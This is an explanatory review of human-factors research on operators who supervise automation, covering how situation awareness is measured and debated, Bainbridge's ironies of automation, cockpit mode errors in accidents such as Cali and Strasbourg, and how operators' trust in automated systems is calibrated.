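# How operators understand automated systems, and how the level of automation affects their situation awareness

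## What is situation awareness, and how is it measured in people who supervise automation?

Automation is the use of machines to do all or part of a task that people would otherwise do themselves. It rarely removes the person altogether. Airline pilots program a flight computer and watch it fly the route, and crews in nuclear plants watch control systems hold temperature and pressure steady. Engineers call this supervisory control. The person, called the operator, sets the system's goals, monitors it, steps in when it goes wrong, and remains responsible for the result. Since the 1980s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, have asked what an operator has to know to do this job. They usually call this situation awareness (SA), which means perceiving the relevant facts of a changing situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what happens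 next.

An air traffic controller in charge of a block of high-altitude airspace has to keep aircraft apart, typically by at least five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Software uses each aircraft's position, speed and planned route to predict where it will be over the next several minutes, and alerts her when two aircraft are due to come too close, which controllers call a conflict. While the software works, she doesn't have to search the whole screen for converging pairs. But if it has an outdated flight plan for one aircraft, it may miss a conflict. She then has to find the conflict herself, work out a solution and instruct the pilots, without the prediction she normally relies on.

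Return-to-manual performance is how well an operator does a task by hand after the automation fails. An operator who no longer follows the process closely enough to intervene well is out of the loop. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a talk she gave in London in 2000, Mica Endsley traced this condition to the loss of manual skill and the loss of SA. She attributed the loss of SA to lax monitoring, changes in the feedback the operator receives, and the difference between doing a task and passively watching it.

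Workload is the demand that a task makes on the operator's attention, and automation does not always reduce it. In the results that Endsley collected, pilots reported the same or higher workload in the critical phases of flight, switching automation on in a busy moment added to the load, and people who only monitored a system still found it demanding. Most such findings come from the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which operators rate a task after finishing it for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Workload and SA are different, since a bored controller can have little to do and little idea of the traffic, but they interact. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, had people run an inspection task with unmanned vehicles and found that SA fell by roughly 20% as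 workload rose.

### The three levels

Most of the field still uses Endsley's 1988 definition of situation awareness, which has three levels. Suppose one flight is cruising east at 35,000 feet. A second is climbing through 31,000 feet to 37,000 at 1,000 feet a minute, and both are about four minutes from the point where their tracks cross.

At level 1, perception, the controller has registered the two aircraft's altitudes and headings and noticed that the second aircraft is climbing. At level 2, comprehension, she understands that the climb will pass through the first aircraft's altitude. She also understands the state of the automation, because the absence of an alert is informative only if the software has the right flight plan. At level 3, projection, she sees that in four minutes both aircraft will be at the same place at 35,000 feet unless somebody stops the climb. Much of the second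 and third levels comes from the operator's mental model, her working idea of how the aircraft and the software behave.

An operator can have one level of situation awareness without the next. In December 1995, a Boeing 757 flying from Miami to Cali, Colombia, hit a mountain. In Endsley's account, the crew had accepted a late change of runway and wanted to fly directly to a radio beacon called Rozo. Their chart marked Rozo as R, so they entered R in the flight computer. In the computer's database, R was Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft banked left, away from Cali. The crew took more than a minute to notice, then spent several minutes trying to understand what the automation was doing, which Endsley classed as a loss of level 2. They then turned back towards Cali, still descending. They knew their altitude, but nothing suggests that they knew how close the terrain was. Their display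 showed the route clearly but not the terrain.

### Asking operators what they know

Researchers cannot observe situation awareness directly. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews covering at least 477 studies, counted 38 tools for measuring it. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023), written for people who test new equipment, called for common standards now because automation and AI will make measurement harder. Most of the evidence on supervising automation comes from a few methods, and how far to trust the results depends partly on what each method misses.

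The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988, needs a simulator. Researchers break the operator's job down into goals, list the information each goal requires, and write questions from that list. The operator then works as usual until, at a moment she cannot predict, the simulation freezes and the screens go blank. She answers a batch of questions from memory, such as which aircraft is climbing or which pair will come too close if nobody acts, and the simulation resumes. Her score is the share of her answers that match the true state of the simulation, preferably calculated separately for each level of situation awareness. Under the published protocols, researchers wait at least three minutes before the first freeze, leave three to six minutes between freezes, and ask about ten to fifteen questions at a time.

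For example, in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025; this is Tristan Endsley, not Mica) gave 31 people a simplified cockpit task that NASA designed for non-pilots, and stopped it twelve times in 24 minutes. At each stop, participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level, which a computer drew from a bank of 91. They might have to say whether a certain fuel pump was on (level 1), whether the fuel in a tank was rising or falling (level 2), or whether the tank would drop below its limit within 30 seconds (level 3). The level 2 question requires knowing about every pump connected to the tank and how the pumps interact. Someone who guessed throughout would get about half of the questions right, so a researcher could learn very little from a few questions at a single stop.

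One objection to SAGAT is that it tests memory. A controller has no reason to memorise a call sign printed on her screen if she knows where to look. Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999), in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance in En Route Air Traffic Controllers*, pointed out that controllers sometimes do surprisingly badly on SAGAT questions about information they can normally see. Their alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), leaves the displays on and the traffic moving. They tried it on twelve instructors at a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) training centre. An experimenter rang the controller's telephone line, and once the controller was ready and picked up, read out a question and started a clock. Some questions were about the present, such as which of two named flights was lower, and others were about the future, such as whether two flights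 would get in each other's way. Nearly everyone can answer correctly with the screen in view, so SPAM mainly measures the time taken. The instructors took almost ten seconds to pick up and another four to answer.

SPAM leaves the task running while it asks questions, and an operator who can choose when to answer will tend to wait for a quiet moment. The questions therefore sample the times when her SA is at its best, and a slow answer can mean that she was busy rather than unaware. Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, reported that SPAM scores correlate with workload. She also found that SPAM harmed performance or raised workload in six of the 15 studies that checked for such effects, while SAGAT did so in none of 11. With either method, a question about two particular flights directs the operator's attention to those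 flights. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, long-standing critics of the SA concept, argued in the 1990s that such prompts may change the awareness that the researcher wants to measure.

The easiest method is to have operators rate themselves. With the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), they rate the demands on their attention, how much attention they had to spare, and their understanding of the situation. The usual score is understanding − (demand − supply). SART can be used in any job, takes a minute or two, and doesn't interrupt the task if operators complete it at the end.

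### Why self-ratings and test scores disagree

SART scores should correlate with scores from the question-based methods if they measure the same thing. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports a few moderate correlations between them, but most studies found no significant correlation.

The simplest explanation is that people can't rate their awareness of something they have missed. A controller who hasn't noticed two converging aircraft will sincerely rate her awareness as high. Self-ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload (demand is part of the SART formula). They also shift with the outcome, since people who did well on the task tend to credit themselves with good awareness, whatever they knew at the time. This bias is a problem under supervisory control because, while the software keeps every aircraft apart, the controller may take the clean record as evidence of her own awareness.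 The instructors in the FAA experiment, who used a version of SART with an added scale for SA itself, rated their SA at 45 on average on a scale that ended at 51. Their ratings of SA and understanding correlated at 0.88, so they hardly distinguished between the two.

Confidence is still worth measuring, because an operator who has lost track of the traffic can look again if she realizes it, but will not if she wrongly believes she is still following it. But confidence is different from SA, so a study that reports only self-ratings has not shown what its operators knew.

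To test whether SA could be measured without questions, Smith and colleagues fitted participants with six kinds of sensor, including eye trackers and electrodes for brain activity, and tried to predict their freeze-probe scores from the readings. On data the models had not seen, the predictions accounted for about 36% of the variation in total SA, 26% for projection, 14% for perception and none for comprehension. A system that adapts to its operator might one day use such predictions, but they cannot yet replace the questions.

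### How reliable the measures are

There is little evidence on whether SA tests are reliable, meaning that they give consistent results, although hundreds of studies have examined SA. *Measuring Situation Awareness* found no reliability figures for SART, the most popular self-rating, or for questions asked during the task. One of the reviews it drew on looked for evidence of SAGAT's reliability in five studies. Only two reported any, and that evidence was favourable but of low quality. In a study of nursing students, Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the items in a test are related, ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, where 0.7 is the customary minimum.

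Low consistency is not necessarily a defect if SA has parts that vary independently. In the FAA experiment, the instructors' SAGAT scores on questions about the present and about the future correlated at 0.35, which was not statistically significant. Durso and colleagues wrote that this could be a poor result for two halves of one test, or mild support for the idea that knowing the present and foreseeing the future are separate abilities.

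SAGAT has the best record on validity, meaning whether a test measures what it should. In a 2021 review, Endsley examined how often it detected a difference in SA that theory predicted, for instance between two displays or between novices and experts. It did so in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that had followed the procedure properly. The figure for SPAM was 64%. *Measuring Situation Awareness* therefore recommends SAGAT as current best practice, though it notes that all the evidence for SAGAT's validity came through Endsley's own reviews. Validity also depends on the quality of the questions, because researchers write a new set for each task. Studies of nuclear plant crews have used their own SA measures, which are disputed.

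### Does SA predict performance?

The practical case for measuring SA comes from a talk in 2000, in which Endsley argued that SA affects decisions and decisions affect performance, so improving SA should improve performance. People who score higher on SA do perform better on average, but by less than the theory had led people to expect.

Endsley put the correlation with performance at about 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, re-examined the papers behind those figures and objected to her method. She had averaged only the correlations that reached or came close to statistical significance, on the ground that not every aspect of SA is relevant to every measure of performance. She had also counted a paper as full support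 if at least one of its correlations was significant, which is very likely when a paper reports several. If the true correlation is 0.29 and a study has 24 participants, the median in this set, a single test is significant about 41% of the time. A paper that reports three correlations then has a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.41)³, or about 79%, of finding at least one significant, and this chance approaches certainty as the number of correlations increases.

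The average of all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the papers was 0.29, compared with 0.46 for the filtered ones, and 92% of the individual results were below the filtered average. Some knowledge does not matter for some tasks, as Endsley assumed, but researchers have to decide which pairs are relevant before they see the results. The critics add that the sensitivity percentages for SAGAT and SPAM were calculated with the same counting rule, so those are probably too high as well.

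Bakdash and colleagues (2021) searched more widely and got a similar result. Across 678 effects from 77 papers, covering ten SA measures, they found an average correlation of 0.26, which means SA accounted for about 7% of the variance in performance. The plausible range for a single effect ran from −0.15 to 0.60, a wider spread than sampling error alone explains. They called the link weak and warned that interventions that raise SA may not improve performance meaningfully. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis in the journal *Ergonomics*, describes SA as "moderately positively associated" with task performance. It covers 87 studies from 2000 to 2024, and its 265 effect sizes include both the factors that influence SA and its relation to performance. The two findings may be closer than these descriptions suggest, because a correlation of around 0.3 is conventionally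 considered medium.

The spread deserves more attention than the average, and the FAA experiment suggests one reason for it. An expert observer noted shortcomings in each controller's performance, and the researchers also counted the control actions still needed at the end to get every flight through the sector, with fewer indicating more efficient work. The two measures barely agreed. SA scores did improve on predictions from workload ratings, but controllers who correctly answered more SAGAT questions about the future had fewer actions left, while those who correctly answered more about the present had more. Four controllers who were strong on the present and weak on the future left 24 actions on average, while the two with the opposite profile left eight. The exact figures are unreliable because there were only twelve participants and the statistical procedure used a lenient threshold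 for including predictors. Still, if knowing the present can go with worse results on one measure and better results on another, an overall SA score will correlate with performance well in some studies and badly in others. Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2021), in *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat*, likewise found a curved relation between awareness and performance rather than a steady rise.

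In two scenarios of the same experiment, people posing as pilots and colleagues made deliberate errors, such as reading an instruction back wrongly. Controllers who worked alone caught half of them. None of the SAGAT, SPAM or SART scores from the other scenarios predicted how many errors a controller would catch when working alone. Each scenario had only four errors that counted, so this is weak evidence of no link. The result still matters for supervision because noticing that something has gone wrong is a large part of a supervisor's job.

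Automation should further weaken the link between SA and performance. While the conflict-detection software works, separation between aircraft depends mostly on the software, so an inattentive controller gets nearly the same result as an alert one. The controller's SA starts to matter when the software fails to give an alert. The correlation between SA and performance over long periods of normal operation would therefore be low, even if SA were decisive in the few minutes after a failure.

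### Cause or label?

Some critics doubt that SA is a distinct thing that can be measured. Sarter and Woods wrote in 1995 that SA is "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities". Others have called the concept circular, because loss of SA is used to explain why a controller missed a conflict when the only evidence for the loss is that she missed it. Accident statistics are open to the same suspicion. Endsley cited her own review of major airline accidents from 1989 to 1992, in which problems with SA were a major causal factor in 88% of those that involved human error. Investigators know the outcome, and almost any error looks like a failure to know something once the missing fact has been identified. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, has warned that "loss of SA" then becomes a way to blame the crew.

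Defenders of the concept reply that measuring SA separately from performance removes the circularity. A SAGAT score depends on whether the controller knew the altitudes, not on whether she then kept the aircraft apart. Endsley's theory also holds that good SA makes good performance more likely but doesn't guarantee it. A controller can see a conflict coming and choose a poor remedy, or miss it and be lucky. A modest correlation between SA and performance is therefore consistent with the theory.

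That answers the charge of circularity for experiments, though not for accident reports. But if a high correlation confirms the theory and a low one merely shows that the link is probabilistic, the theory becomes hard to falsify, as Bakdash and colleagues argue. The correlations also do not establish the direction of cause. A controller's skill may explain both why she knows more and why she performs better, in which case a display that raises her SAGAT score might not improve her performance. To find out whether a given kind of automation leaves operators able to take over, a researcher has to make the automation fail and record what they do, using SA scores to help explain it.

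## How do operators learn how an automated system behaves?

Operators build their mental models of an automated system from instruction, practice, feedback during ordinary work, and the failures they witness. According to Endsley, a mental model directs the operator's attention to what matters and supports comprehension and projection.

An operator's model of the system can be much simpler than an engineer's. Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* argues that pilots don't need the engineering details, but must know how the automation gets its information, what it controls and what its targets are. An air traffic controller who uses conflict-detection software should know, for instance, that it uses flight plans as well as positions and speeds.

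Suppose she believes instead that the software extends each aircraft's current track in a straight line. Aircraft at high altitude fly straight most of the time, so her wrong model and the right one usually predict the same alerts, and she may work for months without noticing the difference. She will discover it when a planned turn produces an alert she can't explain or, worse, when an outdated flight plan causes the software to miss a conflict.

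The more reliable the automation, the fewer failures operators see and can learn from. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) cites work suggesting that operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of failure. A pilot with a career of 20,000 flight hours would have about one chance in 500 of ever seeing such a failure.

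### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made this difficulty part of a general argument about automated control. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. She starts by arguing that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator also has to monitor the automation, and when it goes wrong, take over or call someone who can.

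Operators need manual skill to take over from an automated system, and that skill fades without use. They also tend to have to take over when something is already wrong with the process, which requires more skill than usual even though they have had less practice.

Operators need to understand the process they supervise to devise a response to an unfamiliar fault. Bainbridge held that people develop this knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it works, and that they can recall it efficiently only if they use it often. Without practical exercises, people won't understand much of what they are taught in a classroom or remember it. In 1983, many supervisors of automated plants had previously run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the systems relied on those operators' skills, which later generations would not have.

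Even an operator who understands the plant has to know its current condition. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before they took over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. In that time they made predictions and decisions they could use later, rather than memorizing a list of readings. Someone who has to step in quickly when the automation fails has no time for this and must act on very little information.

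Bainbridge concluded from laboratory studies of vigilance that when almost nothing happens on a display, even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching it for more than about half an hour, so monitoring is harder than it looks. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

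If a computer decides faster than an operator can, and on more variables, she can't verify its decisions as it makes them. She can only judge whether they look acceptable. If the company automated the decisions because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should be good enough to approve them.

Bainbridge concluded that automation gives the operator a task that only someone already controlling the process could do. The most successful systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training, because they rarely need anyone to intervene and so give operators little practice. Operators of a plant with frequent alarms get that practice during normal work.

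Most of Bainbridge's argument is reasoning from general psychology. She cited studies of vigilance and of the difference between experienced and inexperienced operators, but none that followed operators over the years as automation took over their work. Her argument matters most for systems such as aircraft in flight, which nobody can simply switch off and which may leave operators a few minutes to think. It matters less if engineers can make a process shut itself down cheaply, because nobody has to take over. It also matters less if a failure develops within seconds, as it can in a pressurized water reactor. No operator could respond in time, however well they understood the plant, so Bainbridge said the response must be automatic.

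### What airline pilots could not predict or explain

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, reported three studies of how pilots of the Boeing 737-300 understood its flight management system. Pilots can type a whole route, with altitudes and speeds, into a keyboard unit for the computer to follow, or dial a single target, such as a heading, into a separate panel. Either way, they have to switch on a mode, a setting that determines which targets the automation follows and how. Short labels on the main flight display show which modes are active.

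An earlier survey by Earl Wiener found that about 55% of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the aircraft were still sometimes surprised by the automation, and about 20% said there were modes and features they didn't understand. To find out what the surprises were, Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline. The 135 who replied had an average of 944 hours on the 737-300.

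In 25 reports, pilots said they couldn't picture the descent path the computer had calculated, so they sometimes couldn't anticipate or understand what the aircraft did to follow it. Another 28 reports concerned modes that changed without a command from the crew. For example, if a pilot selects a rate of climb so high that the airspeed leaves its target range, the system abandons that rate and switches to another mode. A further 54 reports were about problems entering data, which arose because the airline was using three slightly different versions of the software, and a format that worked in one could produce an error message in another.

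One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. They didn't change the cruise altitude in the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. After the crew worked out why and started the descent, the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its calculated path. Researchers call this an automation surprise, meaning that the system does something the operator did not expect, often without any component having failed. Only 15% of the pilots surveyed replied, and those with a story to tell may have been more likely to do so, so the survey shows what kinds of surprise occurred but not how common they were.

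In the second study, Sarter watched ten crews in 15 simulator sessions while they trained for the 737-300. In the early sessions, the crews struggled with basics such as entering data in the right format. By the later sessions, they could follow the standard recipes, and most of their mistakes and questions were about how the parts of the system worked together.

The third study put 20 pilots, one at a time, through an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated aircraft, and six were about to finish their training for the 737-300. Sarter and Woods tested situations that had caused trouble in the earlier studies, and an instructor played both the other pilot and the air traffic controller. Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks, such as changing the route or building a holding pattern, but more than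 14 had difficulty with each of seven other tasks.

For one of those tasks, the researchers asked each pilot, just before take-off, how he would abandon the take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle moves the engine levers to take-off power, and if the pilot pulls them back, it pushes them forward again unless he disconnects it. Sixteen of the 20 pilots didn't mention disconnecting it. When the researchers asked whether they would also do that, three of the 16 realized what they had missed, and two others suggested holding the levers back by hand. Of the four who answered correctly at once, one thought he was following standard procedure and didn't know what the step was for.

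Pilots also had trouble with prediction. Only five expected both main mode labels that appear during the take-off run, and only five knew the height at which the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available. The researchers asked how they would leave the automatic approach mode if a controller suddenly told them to turn away from other traffic. Three pilots knew all three methods, seven knew none, and another seven suggested at least one method that works and at least one that doesn't. When the researchers cut off the signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway, the only sign on the display was that some indications disappeared. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display.

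A lack of instruction alone doesn't explain some of the results, although the airline could have taught its pilots more. Three of the pilots who got the abandoned take-off wrong knew how the autothrottle behaves during take-off but failed to apply that knowledge. Psychologists call this inert knowledge. Other pilots were unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterwards. A pilot can fly for years with such a gap if he keeps to a few familiar methods and never meets the situation that would expose it.

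The experienced pilots' results suggest that ordinary flying fills only some of the gaps in new pilots' knowledge. Five of the six new pilots at some point entered a new target and forgot to switch on a mode to pursue it, compared with two of the 14 experienced ones. A pilot who makes this mistake gets feedback, because the aircraft doesn't do what he wanted. Five of the six new pilots also could not explain how to program an intermediate descent to avoid traffic, while all the experienced ones could. But the two groups differed greatly on only three of the tasks. Abandoned take-offs at 40 knots are rare, and most pilots seem to have learned little about them from 1,000 hours in automated cockpits.

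This pattern supports Bainbridge's premise that operators learn through use and feedback. The evidence is limited because the groups were small and the experienced pilots also had more total flying hours. Sarter and Woods chose the tasks to expose known weaknesses, so the failure rates don't measure how often pilots make these mistakes in service.

### Mode errors and the Strasbourg accident

Wiener said that the three most common questions in automated cockpits were what the system is doing, why it did that, and what it will do next. To answer them, a pilot needs to know the system's rules, for example that the pilot can move the engine levers freely once the aircraft reaches 64 knots. The pilot also needs to know the system's present state, meaning which mode is active and what its target is. Predicting the system's next action requires both, along with some facts about the flight, such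 as how close the aircraft is to an altitude at which the mode will change.

A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is taken when the device is in another, such as typing a password with Caps Lock on. Rosenkrans (2008), writing about a US government and industry review of cockpit automation, quoted a definition of mode confusion that includes both being wrong about which mode is active and not fully understanding how the automation behaves in certain modes. Teaching crews how the modes behave can help with the second problem, but it does much less for a crew that already knows this and has misread which mode is on.

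On a simple device, modes change only when the user does something. Aircraft automation also changes mode when it reaches a target or a protective limit, and the same action by a pilot can have different effects in different circumstances. In Sarter and Woods's account of a 1990 crash at Bangalore, India, an Airbus pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. Within that range, the selection activated a descent mode that set the engines to idle and ignored any altitude limits entered earlier. They inferred that the pilot hadn't expected a mode change and so may not have been watching for one. The crew discovered the change ten seconds before impact.

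The Strasbourg accident may have involved a more basic mode error. On the night of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 was flying from Lyon to Strasbourg. According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, the crew had planned to land on runway 23 but accepted runway 05 after hearing that runway 23 would mean delays. By then they were very close to the start of the approach. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives' *Crash of an Airbus A320-111 on Mt Sainte-Odile* lists 162 hours on the A320 for the captain and 61 for the co-pilot.

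The aircraft began to descend at 3,300 feet a minute instead of the usual 800 or so, according to RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*. It hit Mont Sainte-Odile at 2,620 feet, where it should have been at about 4,300. Flight International reported that 87 of the 96 people on board died.

A pilot could set the A320's descent as either a vertical speed, in feet per minute, or a flight path angle, in degrees. Sarter and Woods described a cockpit in which pilots enter both through the same display. The two entries look almost the same, so a pilot has to check a mode indication to know which one he has made. At about 140 knots, an angle of 3.3 degrees means losing roughly 800 feet a minute. If the crew intended 3.3 degrees but the autopilot was in vertical speed mode, their entry would have commanded a descent of 3,300 feet a minute, about four times as fast.

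Nobody has established that this happened. The official account is the Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993). In the findings reproduced in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992*, the investigators said that the design of the controls for the vertical modes could have contributed to the accident, and they did not exclude a failure of the autopilot's control unit. RVS notes that no definitive explanation emerged for the rate of descent, and Endsley listed the crash only as a "possible" mode awareness error. Some later accounts, such as that of Gouraud and colleagues, state as fact that the pilots selected the wrong units.

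If the mode explanation is correct, the crew were wrong about which mode the autopilot was in, and therefore about what it would do next, even though they might have been able to describe both modes in a classroom. They also had little else to warn them. Visibility was poor, and Flight International reported that Air Inter had chosen not to fit a ground proximity warning system because it produced many false alarms. French regulators did not then require one. The autopilot interface has since changed.

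### Training operators for failures

Sarter and Woods wanted airlines to teach pilots how the parts of the flight management system fit together and have them practise using that knowledge in unusual situations. They also wanted training to continue after pilots entered service, so that pilots could look into the surprises they and their colleagues had met. Bainbridge had suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift or, if that was impossible, giving them practice in a simulator. She wrote that even a primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but an operator who has to recognise a fault from how readings change over time needs one that reproduces those changes.

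A simulator also lets instructors show operators automation failures that they might never see at work. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this with 24 people who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had not. The training reduced insufficient checking but did not eliminate it, so participants could still act on a wrong diagnosis.

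Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make the working system fail more often to give operators experience with failures, because they would stop trusting it. Simulated failures avoid that problem, but instructors can only simulate failures that they know about. She therefore recommended teaching general strategies for dealing with faults rather than a specific response to each one. Written procedures can't cover every possibility either, so operators have to work out what to do when the procedures don't apply. Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

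*The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends that criticism to human factors as a field. It argues that the field tends to treat variation in how people work as a liability to be reduced through training, procedures, design and automation, even though few of those measures would work unless operators adapted them to the situation.

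## When does operators' trust match what the automation can do?

Operators cannot check everything an automated system does, so they have to judge when to depend on it. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives examples of operators depending on automation too much and too little. When a navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Researchers call it misuse when operators depend on automation that is not up to the task, and disuse when they reject automation that is.

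Lee and See define trust as an attitude: the operator expects the system to help her achieve her goals, although she can't be sure it will and stands to lose if it doesn't. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving conflict-detection software to find converging aircraft while she talks to pilots. An operator may trust an automatic function but not use it because she has no time to set it up. *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019), a study of automated driving, links calibrated trust, which matches what the system can do, to the absence of misuse and disuse. Calibrated trust is a reasonable goal for designers, but a researcher who sees disuse can't assume that distrust caused it.

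Suppose the air traffic controller's software detects 98 of every 100 conflicts in advance and recommends a manoeuvre to resolve each one it detects, but only 70 of every 100 recommendations are sound. The controller thinks of it as one tool that is right 84% of the time, the average of the two figures. She therefore expects it to miss 16 conflicts in 100 instead of two, and spends too much time searching the screen herself. She also probably checks too few of the recommendations, because she expects 16 in 100 to be bad when 30 will be.

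The controller's trust lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, because she doesn't distinguish between the parts of the system. It also lacks temporal specificity if she doesn't adjust it when conditions change, such as when a storm forces many aircraft off their planned routes. It has poor resolution if large differences in what the automation can do produce only small differences in how much she trusts it. A controller whose trust is right on average can still have all three problems.

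### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See group the reasons for trusting automation into three categories, which Lee and Neville Moray proposed in 1992. Performance is what the automation does, including its record so far. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the operator is using it for that.

A controller who trusts her conflict-detection software because it has given correct alerts for months is basing her trust on its performance. To use that record well, she has to know which past cases resemble the present one. A thousand correct predictions for aircraft flying straight are weak evidence that the software will be right about an aircraft that is about to turn. If she knows that the software relies on flight plans, she can also base her trust on its process, or how it works. If she knows that its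 designers intended it for high-altitude traffic, she has reason to be careful with it near an airport, where aircraft often turn and descend.

Operators also infer one ground for trust from another, for example by estimating the performance from an understanding of the method, or guessing at the method after watching the performance. Lee and See argue that trust with several grounds tends to be stable, while trust with only one can collapse easily. They took much of this from research on trust between people, where purpose means the other person's loyalty or goodwill. Because a machine has no intentions, they use purpose to mean its designers' intention. *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems* treats their model as built for mechanical automation, and extends it to workplace systems with more human-like intelligence and ways of interacting.

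Researchers have disagreed about what operators base their trust on first. Between people, trust often starts with predictable behaviour and ends in faith. In experiments published in 1996, Muir and Moray found the reverse with a machine: operators began with faith and only later based their trust on how dependable and predictable the system was. Lee and See attribute this to the operators having read a description of the automation's purpose before they saw it work. In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), Jieun Lee (not the John Lee of Lee and See) rebuilt the simulation and ran it with 12 students. Dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout, and faith did not come first. There may be no fixed order, as Lee and See suggest, but with samples this small the difference could also be due to chance.

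### Faults in a simulated dairy plant

Muir and Moray's participants ran a simulated milk pasteurization plant. They could control its pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller, and they rated their trust as they worked. The experimenters introduced faults into the automation to see how these affected the ratings and the choice between manual and automatic control.

Operators' trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced it, including faults that made no difference to the plant's overall performance. Lee and See add that a small fault with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than a large constant error, presumably because operators could compensate for the constant error. Operators used the automation they trusted, monitored it less as their trust grew, and took over when they distrusted it.

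Operators' trust ratings were only partly specific to the function that failed. When one function of an automatic component failed, operators also lost trust in that component's other function, but not in an independent component of the same plant. If the controller in the earlier example used one piece of software both to detect conflicts and to recommend solutions, a few bad recommendations might therefore lead her to doubt its alerts too.

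John Lee and Moray used a similar plant to study how trust changes over time. Lee's (1992) dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, includes four experiments. Some faults were transient and others continued. Both kinds affected trust over several trials, and recovery was also gradual. After a transient fault, trust fell and then rose again. With a continuing fault, trust fell until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it, and then it could recover even though the fault remained.

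Lee and See describe the pattern as exponential, with the largest change straight after the fault and smaller ones later. A simple version of such a rule is

new trust = old trust + k × (trust that current performance warrants − old trust),

where k is the fraction of the gap that closes in each trial. Suppose an operator's trust is 80 on a scale of 100, a fault reduces the warranted level to 40, and k is 0.5. Her trust then goes to 60, 50 and 45 over the next three trials. If an engineer repairs the fault at that point, her trust is too high for the first few trials of the fault and too low for the first few after the repair. A low k protects her from overreacting to a single glitch, but it also keeps her trusting a broken system for longer.

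Trust sometimes stays low after an automated system becomes more reliable. Lee and See suggest one reason: an operator who has switched to manual control can't see how the automatic controller would have done, so she gets no evidence that it has improved. This applies to automation that carries out actions, such as running a pump. An air traffic controller who has stopped believing conflict alerts, by contrast, still sees them and can compare them with the traffic. Jieun Lee found that trust lost to a fault did recover when the system ran without faults, so a lasting loss is not inevitable.

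These dynamics make it hard to name a level of reliability below which operators stop trusting automation. Different studies in Lee and See's review found that trust dropped sharply at 90%, 70% and 60% reliability. Trust also depends on the order of events. Automation that begins badly and improves earns less trust than automation that begins well and deteriorates, even though the operator has more reason to worry about how the second system will perform in the future.

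### Self-confidence and the choice of manual control

An operator deciding whether to use an automatic controller compares it with herself. John Lee therefore asked participants to rate their confidence in their own manual control as well as their trust in the automation. Participants tended to run the plant with whichever they trusted more, their own manual control or the automation. A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each person's standing bias towards manual or automatic control accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how much participants used the three automatic controllers. The bias explained part of that variance, so the figures don't measure the influence of trust alone.

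An operator with calibrated trust can therefore still choose badly between automatic and manual control. Suppose the automation would run the plant correctly 80% of the time and the operator knows it. She would manage 70% by hand but believes she would manage 90%, so she will switch the automation off and do worse. In one study that Lee and See describe, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic aid, even though the aid was modelled on their own performance and did exactly as well. In another, errors by a car navigation aid reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one.

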